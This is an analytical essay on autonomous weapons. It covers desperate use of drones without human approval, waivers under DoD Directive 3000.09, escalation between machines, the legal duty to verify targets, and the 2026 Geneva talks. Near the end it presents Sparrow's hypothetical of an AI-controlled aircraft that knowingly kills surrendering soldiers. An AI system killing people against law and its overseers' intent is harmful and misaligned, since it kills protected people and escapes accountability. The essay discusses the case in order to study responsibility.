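A marked minefield is an older form of autonomous fire inside a boundary. Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, requires forces that lay longer-lasting anti-personnel mines to mark the perimeter, monitor it and keep civilians out with fencing or other means. But armies and armed groups have often left minefields unmarked, and fences fall down after the soldiers leave. *Landmine Monitor 2024* recorded at least 5,757 people killed or injured by mines and explosive remnants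 of war in 2023. Civilians made up 84 percent of those whose status was known.

Defenders of autonomous drones can fairly reply that a drone with a timer and a target filter is more selective than an anti-personnel mine, which explodes under whoever steps on it, perhaps decades after the war. A drone set to attack only tanks should ignore a child, and its battery may run out within an hour.

The earlier formula supports this reply as long as the filter works. For a mine, *m* is 100 percent. Suppose that each of the 40 civilians walks across a minefield and has a 20 percent chance of stepping on a mine. The expected number of wrongful attacks is eight, compared with one for the drone that identifies its targets. Without identification, the drone attacks 20 people, which makes it worse than the minefield during the mission. This is because the drone searches for people, whereas a mine goes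 off only when someone steps on it.

The minefield's fence and warning signs also show civilians where the danger is, so they can walk around it. A geofence lacks this safeguard because it is only an instruction to the weapon, and nobody on the ground can see it. An army could publish the boundary and the hours, as navies do with exclusion zones, but the enemy could then move its tanks elsewhere.

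The timer ends the danger only if the fail-safe works. A drone that crashes in a field without disarming leaves behind an unmarked live warhead. The same protocol shows how reliable a fail-safe needs to be. It requires anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days, with no more than one in ten failing to do so, and a backup must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days.

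## What happens when a force is desperate?

Desperate use means switching to autonomous fire because the user is losing, cut off or overwhelmed. A commander who normally insists on human approval, a small geofence and a short time limit may abandon all three when desperate. The commander will probably drop human approval first, because it needs a working radio link, a trained person and time, which a losing force runs short of.

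### Why does approval become so costly?

Ukraine now depends on drones for most of its attacks. Officials cited by The Cipher Brief said drones destroyed more than 80 percent of the enemy targets hit by the end of 2025. Fedorov, the former defence minister, put the drone share of battlefield strikes at 95 percent (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). An army this dependent on drones loses most of its firepower when jamming cuts the links to its pilots. Terminal guidance helps only if the pilot found a target before the link failed.

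Pilots are scarce too. Russia's elite drone unit, Rubicon, hunts them behind the front, and one Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a week. The Cipher Brief puts Ukrainian frontline units at 50 to 60 percent of their authorised strength, with some as low as 30 percent. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) describes how a Ukrainian unit called Lasar's Group has responded by putting a single operator in charge of a whole raid. The operator may still approve every attack, but would have only six seconds for each if five drones reached their targets in the same 30 seconds.

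Attackers can also arrive faster than people can approve shots. Suppose 60 attack drones reach a city over ten minutes, a crew needs 20 seconds to approve each interception, and interceptors hit 90 percent of the time. The crew can approve 30 shots, which stop 27 drones, and 33 get through. If the interceptors fire without approval, only six get through. But if 20 drones arrive at an even pace, the crew can approve every shot and stop as many as the autonomous system would, so requiring approval puts more lives at risk only when the attack is too big for the crew.

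Desperation also changes how sure a commander wants to be before attacking. Suppose the software gives a probability *p* that an object is a real target. If *L* is the harm from leaving a real target alone and *E* is the harm from attacking the wrong thing, attacking reduces the expected harm when

*p* > *E* / (*E* + *L*).

A commander who thinks a mistaken attack is nine times worse than a missed target will attack only when an object is more than 90 percent likely to be a target. A commander who expects to be overrun may think a missed target is nine times worse than a mistaken attack, and will use the same software to attack anything above 10 percent. Near that threshold, about nine out of ten objects are not targets. The commander also decides how much weight to give the harm of a mistaken attack (*E*), even though the people it would kill may be strangers on the other side of the front.

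### How quickly can a force drop the rule?

Just Security describes some weapons that only doctrine and policy stop from attacking autonomously. An army can drop human approval for such weapons with an order or a software update.

An order can overturn even an old, firmly held rule. The US had long opposed unrestricted submarine warfare, in which submarines sink merchant ships without warning, and had joined a 1930 treaty that required submarines to get merchant crews to safety before sinking their ships. Within hours of Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. It acted so quickly partly because naval planners had discussed the change for months. An army that has already built and tested an autonomous mode has done much of the preparation for a similar change.

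### What have Ukrainians said and done?

Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets in the final stages, according to *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (2026), an article from the government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media. The article also says Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons. The prohibition may be an internal instruction, in which case outsiders can't tell who may lift it or when.

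As minister, Fedorov said Ukraine "needs to remove UAV operators from the battlefield". The Cipher Brief describes a near-term goal of letting pilots fly from anywhere in Ukraine and an ultimate goal of full autonomy. Only full autonomy removes human approval. In late 2025, Ukrainian ground robots held frontline positions for 45 days while soldiers controlled them from safe places, so an army can take its people out of danger and still have them make the decisions. But remote control needs a communications link, and full autonomy becomes more attractive as Russia gets better at jamming.

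If it happened as Kokhanovskyy described, the "Terminator mode" test would be the clearest case of Ukrainians dropping human approval. According to UNITED24 Media, ten quadcopters took part, and people learned the result only by flying other drones over the area afterwards. The quadcopters had reportedly hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. Without video of the attack, nobody could have checked what the software had detected when it selected these targets, or whether it had missed anyone trying to surrender.

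Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that a state facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible". In *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) worries that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting completely.

Ukraine's record suggests that a desperate force doesn't necessarily give up human approval. The country had been fighting for its survival for almost four years when Sumlenny said that its forces were avoiding fully automatic strikes, partly because the drones might hit friendly equipment. This practical reason for restraint protects soldiers more than civilians, and it will weaken as the software gets better at recognising friendly vehicles, even if the software gets no better at recognising civilians.

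### What can US officials waive in an emergency?

In the US, an autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Paragraph 4.2 of the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) lets the Deputy Secretary of Defense waive those reviews "in cases of urgent military need" if one of the three officials asks. The directive doesn't define urgent need or limit how long a waiver can last.

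The waiver removes only the senior reviews, in which officials outside the programme verify the weapon's testing, training and legal review. The programme must still carry out the tests and the legal review, and designers must still allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't require a person to approve every shot, with or without a waiver. Still, the senior reviews are an independent check, which is most useful when the people running a programme are in a hurry.

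Human Rights Watch counts the waiver among the directive's significant loopholes. It also notes that a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review, which suggests that officials had little need for a waiver up to that point.

The reviews also don't apply to supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as the targets are objects and not people. Another exception covers a weapon with no mode in which it is "intended to function" autonomously. That wording seems to exempt a drone capable of autonomous attack if the military intends to use it only with human approval. In a crisis, the remaining barrier would be another paragraph, which requires the commanders of major US commands to get specific approval before using or modifying such weapons outside these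 exceptions. The Deputy Secretary could waive that approval too.

According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws, the Secretary of Defense must now notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of a waiver, stating the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. The duty covers any successor to the directive, so the update that the White House ordered in June can't remove it. But at the average pace of the campaign against Iran, US forces would strike about 10,000 targets before the notice was due.

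Britain has more room to relax its practice, because its public wording is looser. The Ministry of Defence says it has no intention of developing a fully autonomous weapon, but it requires only "context-appropriate human involvement" in systems that identify, select and attack targets. *Killing By Code*, a briefing by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, calls this "vague to the point of meaninglessness". That goes a little far, since the wording does rule out systems with no human involvement. But without changing that wording, ministers in a crisis could decide that drawing a search area was enough involvement.

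### The 2025 withdrawals from the landmine ban

The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving it. All five border Russia, which had never joined. Their governments argued that the military threat had grown and that their armies needed every available means of defence.

None of the five countries was at war. They gave up a commitment that all of them had made within the previous 25 years because they feared a future defeat. But threat alone doesn't explain the decision, because Norway also borders Russia and kept its commitment.

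The convention's drafters anticipated that a desperate state might try to leave during a war. A withdrawal takes effect after six months, but if the departing state is then in an armed conflict, it stays bound until the conflict ends. Ukraine therefore couldn't free itself by withdrawing until its war ended. In July 2025, because it believed its survival was at stake, it announced that it was suspending the convention's operation instead. The convention has no provision for suspension, and several other members objected.

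Withdrawing from the mine ban convention differs from allowing autonomous fire in some important ways. Parliaments debated the withdrawals in public and other countries had months of warning, whereas an army can change a software setting quickly and in secret. No treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons, so a government that relaxes its own rule breaks no promise to other states. Turning off human approval also takes effect on the next flight, whereas a country that leaves the convention still has to lay the mines. These differences suggest that restraint on autonomous fire would give way more easily than the mine ban did.

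### Could a supreme emergency justify it?

The best-known argument for breaking the rules of war in extreme danger comes from the American philosopher Michael Walzer. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he argues that a "supreme emergency" can permit a state to override even the protection of civilians. The danger must be imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind. Walzer counts the threat of conquest by Nazi Germany as such a danger, but not the threat of ordinary defeat.

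Walzer's main example is Britain's bombing of German cities early in the Second World War, when Britain had few allies and almost no other way to strike Germany. British bombers were also too inaccurate to hit much besides cities. The Butt Report, a 1941 study for the British government, found that of the aircraft whose crews claimed to have attacked their target, only about one in three had come within five miles of it.

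A defender of autonomous fire could argue from this that if extreme danger can excuse killing civilians on purpose, it can surely excuse a greater risk of killing them by mistake. The argument holds if one accepts Walzer's premise, which many philosophers and lawyers don't, but it covers very few cases. A brigade that is about to lose a town isn't facing the end of its country, let alone something comparable to Nazi rule.

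Shooting down a mass of incoming drones is the most convincing case for firing without approval, and it doesn't depend on Walzer's argument from supreme emergency. That excuse is needed mainly for weapons that seek out and attack vehicles or people where civilians remain.

A more practical argument is that forces will drop the rule in an emergency whatever it says, so governments should write down an exception with conditions. An army that plans openly for an autonomous mode can at least test it and train crews to use it. The risk is that officers will then regard the mode as a normal option and use it sooner.

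### Who decides what counts as an emergency?

Each side decides for itself whether it faces an emergency. Russian leaders have also described the war in Ukraine as a matter of their country's survival, so in practice both the Ukrainian army and the invading Russian army could have used an exception for existential threats.

Emergency measures also tend to outlast the danger. Walzer thought that Britain's excuse for bombing German cities had lapsed by the time the Soviet Union and the United States were in the war, yet most of the bombing came later, including the raids on Hamburg in 1943 and Dresden in 1945. By then, Britain had built the bombers and trained the crews, and it kept using them.

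Weapons get the least testing when the need for them seems greatest. To be 95 percent confident that a weapon attacks the wrong target in fewer than 1 percent of its attacks, testers need about 300 independent trials without a mistake. After ten trials without a mistake, they can only be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 26 percent. Kokhanovskyy's ten quadcopters would have given even less assurance, because they flew together in the same conditions, presumably with the same software.

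When one side makes an exception to a rule, its opponents copy it, which can weaken the rule both during the war and afterward. At the Nuremberg trials, the German admiral Karl Dönitz cited written testimony that the US Navy had also waged unrestricted submarine warfare. The tribunal found that Dönitz had broken the law on submarine warfare, but said it had not based his sentence on those breaches.

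Drones are easier to copy because they fall in enemy territory, sometimes with readable code, as in the Zaporizhzhia case that Katola (2026) describes in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*. It is hard to say who is copying whom. Kokhanovskyy dates Ukraine's test to about mid-2024. In February 2025, according to Just Security, Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition that can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. Both armies faced the same pressure from jamming, so each might have developed such a weapon independently.

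### What if machines respond to machines?

If both sides remove human approval, their weapons may react to each other faster than either government can follow. Suppose one drone mistakenly attacks another, and each side's software responds to every attack with one and a half times as much force. After ten rounds, the response is about 58 times the size of the original attack. Ten rounds take five minutes if each takes 30 seconds. If officers take half an hour to approve each response, the same ten rounds take five hours, which gives somebody time to telephone the other side or decide not to respond.

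Financial markets have already had an accident of this kind. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped drive US share prices down by several percent within minutes. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software then paused trading in a key futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Five seconds was enough because the exchange could stop all the traders at once. No equivalent authority can pause two opposing armies, so the side that paused first would fear being hit while it waited.

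Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, explored the problem in a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). They found that the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation the players hadn't intended. One game with invented forces isn't enough to establish how likely this is in reality.

The danger from a mistaken attack is probably greatest before a war starts, for example when rival navies send armed drones into the same disputed waters. Russia and Ukraine already attack each other every day, so one more mistaken attack between them would change little. A desperate force can still widen a war by accident if a drone that has lost its link strays over a neutral country and attacks something there.

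### Which safeguards could survive the pressure?

**Limiting autonomous fire to defence** looks the most durable, provided the limit is on the type of target rather than the purpose of the attack. A losing army can describe almost any attack as defensive, but it is much harder to describe a lorry as an incoming missile. The US exception for defending bases and crewed vehicles comes close to such a limit. Software that can recognise only fast-approaching aircraft and missiles is also no use for hunting soldiers, however desperate its owner becomes. Such a limit doesn't protect friendly pilots, as the Patriot shootdowns showed.

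This would meet the needs of the city under mass attack but not those of the brigade whose drones have lost their links. The brigade has to choose between weapons that need a person, such as drones that trail a fibre-optic cable and so can't be jammed by radio, and autonomous attack with all its risks.

Testing has to happen in peacetime. The US directive already requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt. A government could add that no emergency waiver can apply to a mode that fires without human approval unless that mode has passed. This would reward armies for preparing, but it would also mean building and perfecting a mode they say they don't intend to use. An army will find it easier to switch on a mode that has been well tested.

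Permission to fire without human approval could expire automatically after, say, 24 hours unless somebody renewed it. The timer would have to run inside the weapon, because a drone that has lost its link can't receive an order to stop. Renewal can easily become a habit. Under a 1976 US law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents renewed the one declared over Iran in November 1979 for more than four decades. Automatic expiry would be more effective if a different, more senior officer had to approve each renewal after seeing what the weapon had hit so far.

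Requiring a named commander to record their authorisation would prevent the uncertainty that followed the Minab strike, when the Pentagon didn't say who had approved it. The record would have to be stored outside the drone, which usually destroys itself. It should also include the commander's reasons, the area, the target types and the evidence that civilians had left. The threat of a later inquiry may not deter an officer who expects to be killed or captured soon, so the commander who authorises the strike should be outside the unit under attack.

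A government could enforce that with a lock. From the 1960s, the US fitted nuclear weapons in Europe with coded locks, so that the troops who held them couldn't use them without a code from higher up. Drones are harder to lock because they are cheap and numerous, and the workshops that repair them can often replace their software. A unit that has lost contact with its headquarters also couldn't receive the code. Commanders could give out codes in advance, but then the unit most likely to misuse the autonomous mode could already unlock it.

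## What do the law and military rules require of the human?

The law of war places its duties on people. Nobody can put a targeting aid or an autonomous weapon on trial, so a person must always judge whether an attack is lawful. But no treaty requires a person to approve each shot, and governments disagree about how far in advance and how broadly people may make that judgement.

### The duty to verify a target

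Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, adopted in 1977, anyone who plans an attack or decides to launch it must take every feasible step to check that the target is a military one, and not a civilian or civilian property. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the protocol. The US, Israel and Iran are not, but the duty to verify is widely accepted as customary law, which binds every state.

Sari divides verification into four steps:

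1. Gather information about the possible target and its surroundings.
2. Judge how reliable that information is.
3. Decide whether the law allows an attack on such a person or object.
4. Confirm that the person or object about to be hit is the one that passed the first three steps.

The fourth step matters because the duty concerns a particular object. In *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026), a shorter version of the argument, Sari points out that the lawfulness of targeting rocket launchers as a class doesn't establish whether a sensor has found a launcher or an ice-cream van.

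When states negotiated the protocol, Switzerland and Austria thought that only senior commanders could realistically perform these duties. Britain's military manual now extends them to "single soldiers opening fire on their own initiative". The duties apply to anyone with any discretion over how the attack is carried out, so an officer who can reject a targeting aid's nomination must verify it. If superiors leave that officer no real chance to refuse, more of the responsibility should fall on those superiors.

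Sari also argues that militaries choose a target by gradually narrowing the options. In NATO's procedure, political leaders decide which kinds of target staff may consider. Staff then find candidates, study them and test the intelligence, and a formal review determines whether each is a lawful target. Commanders choose which of the approved targets to attack, and the crew makes a final identification. People still do much of this when they use an autonomous weapon, because they choose the category of target, write the target profile and set the confidence level required for the weapon to attack.

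The claim that an autonomous weapon "selects its own targets" is therefore only partly true. People handle the earlier stages, but the weapon makes the final selection, and a mistake there can kill the driver of the ice-cream van however careful those people were.

### How certain must an attacker be?

National manuals differ, and none of the standards that Sari collects is a percentage.

| Source | Standard |
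|---|---|
| ICRC commentary on the protocol | Seek more information even if there is only "slight doubt" |
| France and Spain | Reasonable certainty that the target is lawful |
| Norway | More likely than not that the target is lawful |
| Britain | Treat the target as civilian if there is "substantial doubt" |
| United States | Honest belief in good faith, and never "mere speculation" |

Sari sides with scholars who think the required certainty should depend on the military value of the attack and the harm a mistake would do. This is sensible, although it gives a commander who exaggerates a target's value an excuse to check less.

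Reaching the required certainty is also only part of the duty. If nine in ten names on a list are correct, each name would satisfy Norway's standard, but an officer who had time to examine the intelligence and checked only that the target was male would not have done everything feasible to verify the target. The US manual says that being a man of military age is not enough by itself to justify an attack. In 2006, Israel's Supreme Court required "most thoroughly verified" information before an attack on a civilian accused of taking part in hostilities. If, as reported, the only check on Lavender's names was that the target was male, that check fell far short of the court's standard.

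The duty concerns effort, not results. An attacker who checks properly and still makes an honest mistake has not broken it.

### What must an operator check before accepting a recommendation?

Suppose a targeting aid recommends a strike on a lorry labelled as a rocket launcher. The operator needs to know what evidence supports the label, how old that evidence is, and whether its sources are independent of each other. Denmark's manual calls for several types of intelligence, preferably independent ones. The operator must also check whether the lorry is a military objective now, and whether the lorry on the screen is the one in the intelligence report.

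The rules on proportionality and precautions also require somebody to estimate the harm to nearby civilians, compare it with the military advantage, and consider whether another weapon or a later strike would do less damage. A confidence score of 95 percent on the target's label doesn't help with these judgments, because it only concerns whether the label is correct.

The operator does not have to do all the work alone. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the UN war crimes tribunal said commanders must set up an effective intelligence system and direct their forces to use the technical means available. The operator can then rely on colleagues' checks, but must know which checks they made.

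Approval also goes out of date. Britain's manual requires staff to keep reviewing target lists, since a building that houses an enemy headquarters may stop being a lawful target when the headquarters moves. The Danish and Norwegian manuals say explicitly that a place on an approved list doesn't satisfy the duty. The US manual's first example of a feasible precaution is reviewing the accuracy and reliability of the information. If commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence before the Minab strike, as CNN's sources say, they do not appear to have followed that guidance.

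### What must a commander foresee before launching an autonomous weapon?

The user of an autonomous weapon has to answer the same questions without knowing what it will hit. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) calls for an advance assessment of every possible strike, which must also allow for foreseeable changes.

A commander who authorises a drone to attack tanks in a two-by-five-kilometre strip between 14:00 and 15:00 needs to know what else its software might mistake for a tank, and how it performs in rain, in smoke or against decoys. The ICRC compares using a weapon without understanding its likely effects to "blind firing". In its view, an attack would also be indiscriminate if a weapon were sent after troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it.

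Proportionality is harder, because the harm depends on where the tank is. Suppose a tank could stop in any of 20 places in the strip, all equally likely. Nineteen are empty fields, and the other is beside a farmhouse where 12 people are sheltering and would probably die in a strike. The expected number of deaths per strike is 0.6, which a commander might accept to destroy a tank, even though 12 deaths might be excessive.

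Under the ICRC's approach, the commander can't rely on the average, because one of the possible strikes would be unlawful. The commander would have to exclude the farmhouse and a margin around it, or program the drone to hold fire near buildings. But governments and lawyers disagree about whether each strike is a separate attack or the whole mission is a single attack. A government that took the second view might try to defend relying on the average.

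The military advantage can change as well. Destroying a tank that is about to enter a battle gives a greater advantage than destroying the same tank after its unit has withdrawn.

A person's legal protection from attack may depend on their motives. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A thief who plans to sell them for personal gain remains protected, while one who takes them to help the enemy loses protection for as long as the act lasts. The two could look identical on camera. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to presume civilian status in cases of doubt, and a weapon can apply that presumption only if its software registers uncertainty.

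### Can a machine do part of the legal checking?

The ICRC accepts that machines can do technical tasks but says people must determine whether an attack is lawful. They have to do so before activating an autonomous weapon, because nobody intervenes afterwards.

Sari objects that the fourth step, confirming the particular object, can't happen at activation because the weapon hasn't found an object yet. If the law reserved every part of verification for people, nobody could lawfully use an autonomous weapon, but the ICRC would ban only some of these weapons and restrict the rest. Sari concludes that the law must allow the machine to do part of the verification.

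The ICRC can reasonably reply that the weapon's final match can count as a technical task if people have limited the area and the target profile so tightly that anything matching the profile is bound to be a lawful target. On that reading, the two positions are close for a Harpy hunting military radars in an empty desert.

The SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb, recognises targets by features it has learned from data. Those features stand in for the facts that determine whether a target is lawful, and may be poor substitutes. The pilot normally assigns a target to each bomb. The manufacturer says users set their own policy on whether a bomb may attack something else if it can't find that target.

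Sari's argument also creates a problem for proportionality, which attackers can assess fully only once they know the actual target. Sari sees three ways to deal with this:

- The weapon can send its sensor data to a person, who makes the judgement. This takes time and needs a communications link.
- The weapon can make the judgement itself, but specialists widely agree that current software can't weigh civilian harm against military advantage.
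- The weapon can break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians or their property. This asks least of the software, but the weapon would often return without attacking.

The third option looks best for the tank-hunting drone, provided that it can recognise a farmhouse and accepts that it will lose some tanks.

Sari argues that if people can feasibly verify a target more reliably than the machine can, the duty to do everything feasible requires commanders to involve them, other things being equal. The law could therefore require human approval for an attack on a parked lorry but not for one on an incoming missile, even if the same weapon carried out both.

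### Legal review of new weapons

A legal review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I must establish whether international law would prohibit a new weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The US carries out similar reviews under its own policy.

Reviewers of an autonomous weapon need to see how it performs in the places and weather where troops will use it. The ICRC considers a weapon unlawful everywhere if people can't understand, predict or explain what it will do, because nobody can direct such a weapon at a specific target. The ICRC is especially concerned about weapons that keep learning after activation, since by the time they attack they may no longer behave as they did when they passed the review.

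Software updates cause a similar problem, but more slowly. Engineers may retrain a recognition model overnight, while a full review can take months. As a practical compromise, reviewers could decide in advance which changes require a new review, such as adding a type of target or lowering the confidence threshold.

Targeting aids may go unreviewed. Most of the national definitions that Sari collects describe a weapon as something intended to kill, injure or damage, and a program that gives an officer a list does none of these directly. But a "weapon system" includes the sensors, computers and communications links that a weapon needs to work. The same targeting software could need a review if engineers connected it directly to a missile launcher, but not if it only displayed its results on a screen. This difference in connection is a weak reason to treat the two differently when the officer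 at the screen approves nearly everything, and governments are free to review both.

### Who answers for an unlawful attack?

A state is responsible for violations by its armed forces, even if no one can identify the person at fault. The draft text from the talks on autonomous weapons says that this responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". Punishing an individual is much harder, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, though some courts accept recklessness.

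Mistaken strikes rarely led to prosecutions even before militaries used AI. In 2015, a US aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. US investigators found that the crew and commanders had misidentified the building, and the military disciplined 16 people but charged none with a crime. After NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, a committee at the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal advised against an investigation. It said the aircrew were not responsible for being given the wrong target, and that senior leaders had relied on wrong information from another agency.

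Targeting aids add more people to such a chain. An engineer trained the model, an analyst accepted its label, and an officer approved the strike, and each may honestly have believed that someone else had checked. With an autonomous weapon, no officer approved the particular strike, so investigators would focus on the commander who launched the weapon. There could be grounds for a criminal case if the commander knew that civilian buses would probably trigger it, but there might be nobody to convict if it had passed its tests and then failed in an unforeseen way.

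Human approval makes it easier to identify the last person involved, but that person may not be the most blameworthy. An operator who had 20 seconds to check a target is easier to prosecute than the commander who set that pace.

### What does Directive 3000.09 require?

The Pentagon's directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the US explained that the phrase requires broad human involvement in "decisions about how, when, where, and why the weapon will be employed", but not manual control of the weapon.

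US policy allows a person's judgement to cover many attacks in advance, and how much judgement is appropriate varies with the weapon and the mission. A commander could satisfy the policy by deciding to send a drone after tanks in a particular strip of land for an hour. If the policy required approval of each shot, someone would also have to look at each tank before the drone attacked it.

The directive's requirements give the phrase some substance. Weapons must complete their engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. If they can't, they must stop or request further input. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls. The emergency waiver doesn't remove these requirements.

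The directive covers autonomous weapons that nobody can halt, since it treats supervised weapons, which operators can halt, as only one kind of autonomous weapon. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an essay on US policy, therefore overstates the rule when it says that in practice operators must also be able to intervene and override a weapon.

### What has Congress required?

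Congress has addressed human involvement most directly for nuclear weapons. The defence authorisation act for 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2023, Senator Edward Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and others introduced a stricter bill that would have barred federal funding for an autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

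The 2026 act added a duty to report waivers, but neither it nor the 2025 act requires a person to approve each conventional strike. A legal minimum like the five seconds ARI proposes would be a much bigger change, because it would give the Pentagon less say over what counts as "appropriate" judgement.

### The draft text in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than a decade. Since 2024, a group of government experts has been drafting "elements of an instrument", a phrase that leaves open whether the result would be binding. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December draft, states that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus".

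The June 2026 version covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator. It excludes a system when the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined "the specific target or group of targets". According to a UN transcript, the chair explained during the final session before the November conference that a category is different from a group. If people choose a category, such as enemy tanks, and the weapon finds the individual tanks, the text covers the weapon.

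As it stood in August, the draft would prohibit weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also called for realistic testing, and for weapons whose workings are predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. People would have to exercise judgement and control appropriate to the context. But the June text says this does not mean constant, direct human control, so even a binding version wouldn't necessarily require approval of each shot.

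At the March 2026 session, the US delegation still rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute essay. The US argues that existing law already demands human judgement, that no single standard fits every weapon, and that fixed rules could put it at a disadvantage against enemies who ignore them. The argument about disadvantage applies to almost any limit on weapons, and states have accepted such limits before. The argument about a single standard is stronger against a rule on every shot than against this draft, whose requirements already vary with the context.

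Russia also says that existing law is sufficient. It argued in a 2024 working paper, cited by the legal news service Jurist, that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests and proceed by consensus.

In its August working paper, the ICRC called the draft "a strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a treaty in 2027. It also regretted that the draft does not ban autonomous weapons that target people and no longer includes an earlier provision limiting attacks to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC fears that once such weapons exist, police forces and criminals could acquire them.

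### What did the November 2026 conference decide?

The convention's parties met in Geneva in November for their Seventh Review Conference, which could have opened treaty negotiations. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or made the weaker commitment of being open to negotiating one. That is a large number for a convention with 128 parties.

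It wasn't enough, because the convention works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. Jurist reports that opposition from major military powers, including the US and Russia, prevented a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The conference instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. States will decide afterwards whether to make it binding.

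The Swiss foreign ministry and Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The experts now have a mandate to write an instrument, but the states that blocked a treaty in 2026 can block one again in 2028.

The supporters could negotiate outside this convention, as governments did when they agreed the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions without the US or Russia. Such a treaty would bind only the states that joined it, though it might also put pressure on others.

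### Why are targeting aids mostly outside the talks?

Targeting aids fall outside the talks' definition because a person makes the decision. The ICRC excludes such software from its position paper for the same reason. Elsewhere, the ICRC says that a system that feeds information to a weapon is not an autonomous weapon "where there is a human decision-maker".

The exclusion is limited because the draft covers a "combination" of weapons and technological components, which needn't all be inside one drone. A headquarters program that assigned targets to drones without human approval would therefore seem to be covered, as it would be under CSIS's proposed definition. It would not be covered if an officer approved each target, even if the officer spent only a second on each one. Sari notes that some states worry that such cursory approval could be used to avoid the rules.

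Governments could cover targeting aids in one of three ways.

**Extending the Geneva talks** to targeting aids would cover them together with weapons that fire without approval, which suits software that can switch from recommending a target to attacking it. But it would also reopen a definition that took years to draft and give opponents another reason to withhold consensus.

A separate process could focus on what makes human approval effective, such as time to review, independent evidence, records of rejected targets and tests of whether operators catch errors. It would take longer to start, and neither set of rules could end up covering a system that switches between requiring approval and firing without it.

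Broader agreements on military AI already exist. The US launched a political declaration on responsible military use of AI in 2023, and dozens of countries have endorsed it. It covers decision-support software as well as weapons, but isn't legally binding. Adding detailed standards for targeting aids to an agreement like this would probably be the quickest of the three options, but also the one a government could most easily ignore in a war.

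Whichever route governments choose, existing law already requires an officer who accepts a targeting aid's recommendation to do everything feasible to verify the target. Governments could write down what this duty means for such software without waiting for a treaty.

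## Is human confirmation the right place to draw the line?

Existing law doesn't require a person to approve each shot, so supporters of such a requirement need moral or practical reasons for it. Some opponents think approval gives false comfort, some think existing law and policy are enough, and some expect machines to harm fewer civilians than soldiers do.

### Must a person confirm each lethal attack?

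The best-known reason is that somebody must answer for each death. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, imagines an aircraft under the control of an advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The AI has not misidentified them. It knows that they are surrendering and has a reason for killing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Prosecutors would charge a human pilot with a war crime, but here Sparrow finds nobody they could fairly charge:

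- **The programmers** may have warned the buyers of the risk. If the machine learns from experience, it will also make choices they could not predict. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown children do.
- **The commander** accepted some risk by launching the aircraft, as an artillery officer does by firing a shell. But the more the machine really chooses its own targets, the less the commander controls the choice.
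- **The machine** cannot take the blame, because it is hard to imagine what punishing it would involve.

Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical because killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them "like vermin". He also argues that relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for a death and why it happened.

This argument doesn't apply to most current weapons. Sparrow concedes that if a weapon's autonomy only makes it somewhat unpredictable, "the analogy with existing weapons may be close enough", and the commander is responsible. That fairly describes a Harpy or a tank-hunting drone, neither of which has reasons for what it does. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a paper in the Journal of Applied Philosophy, goes further and calls it incoherent to imagine a machine that makes genuine decisions but can't be responsible for them.

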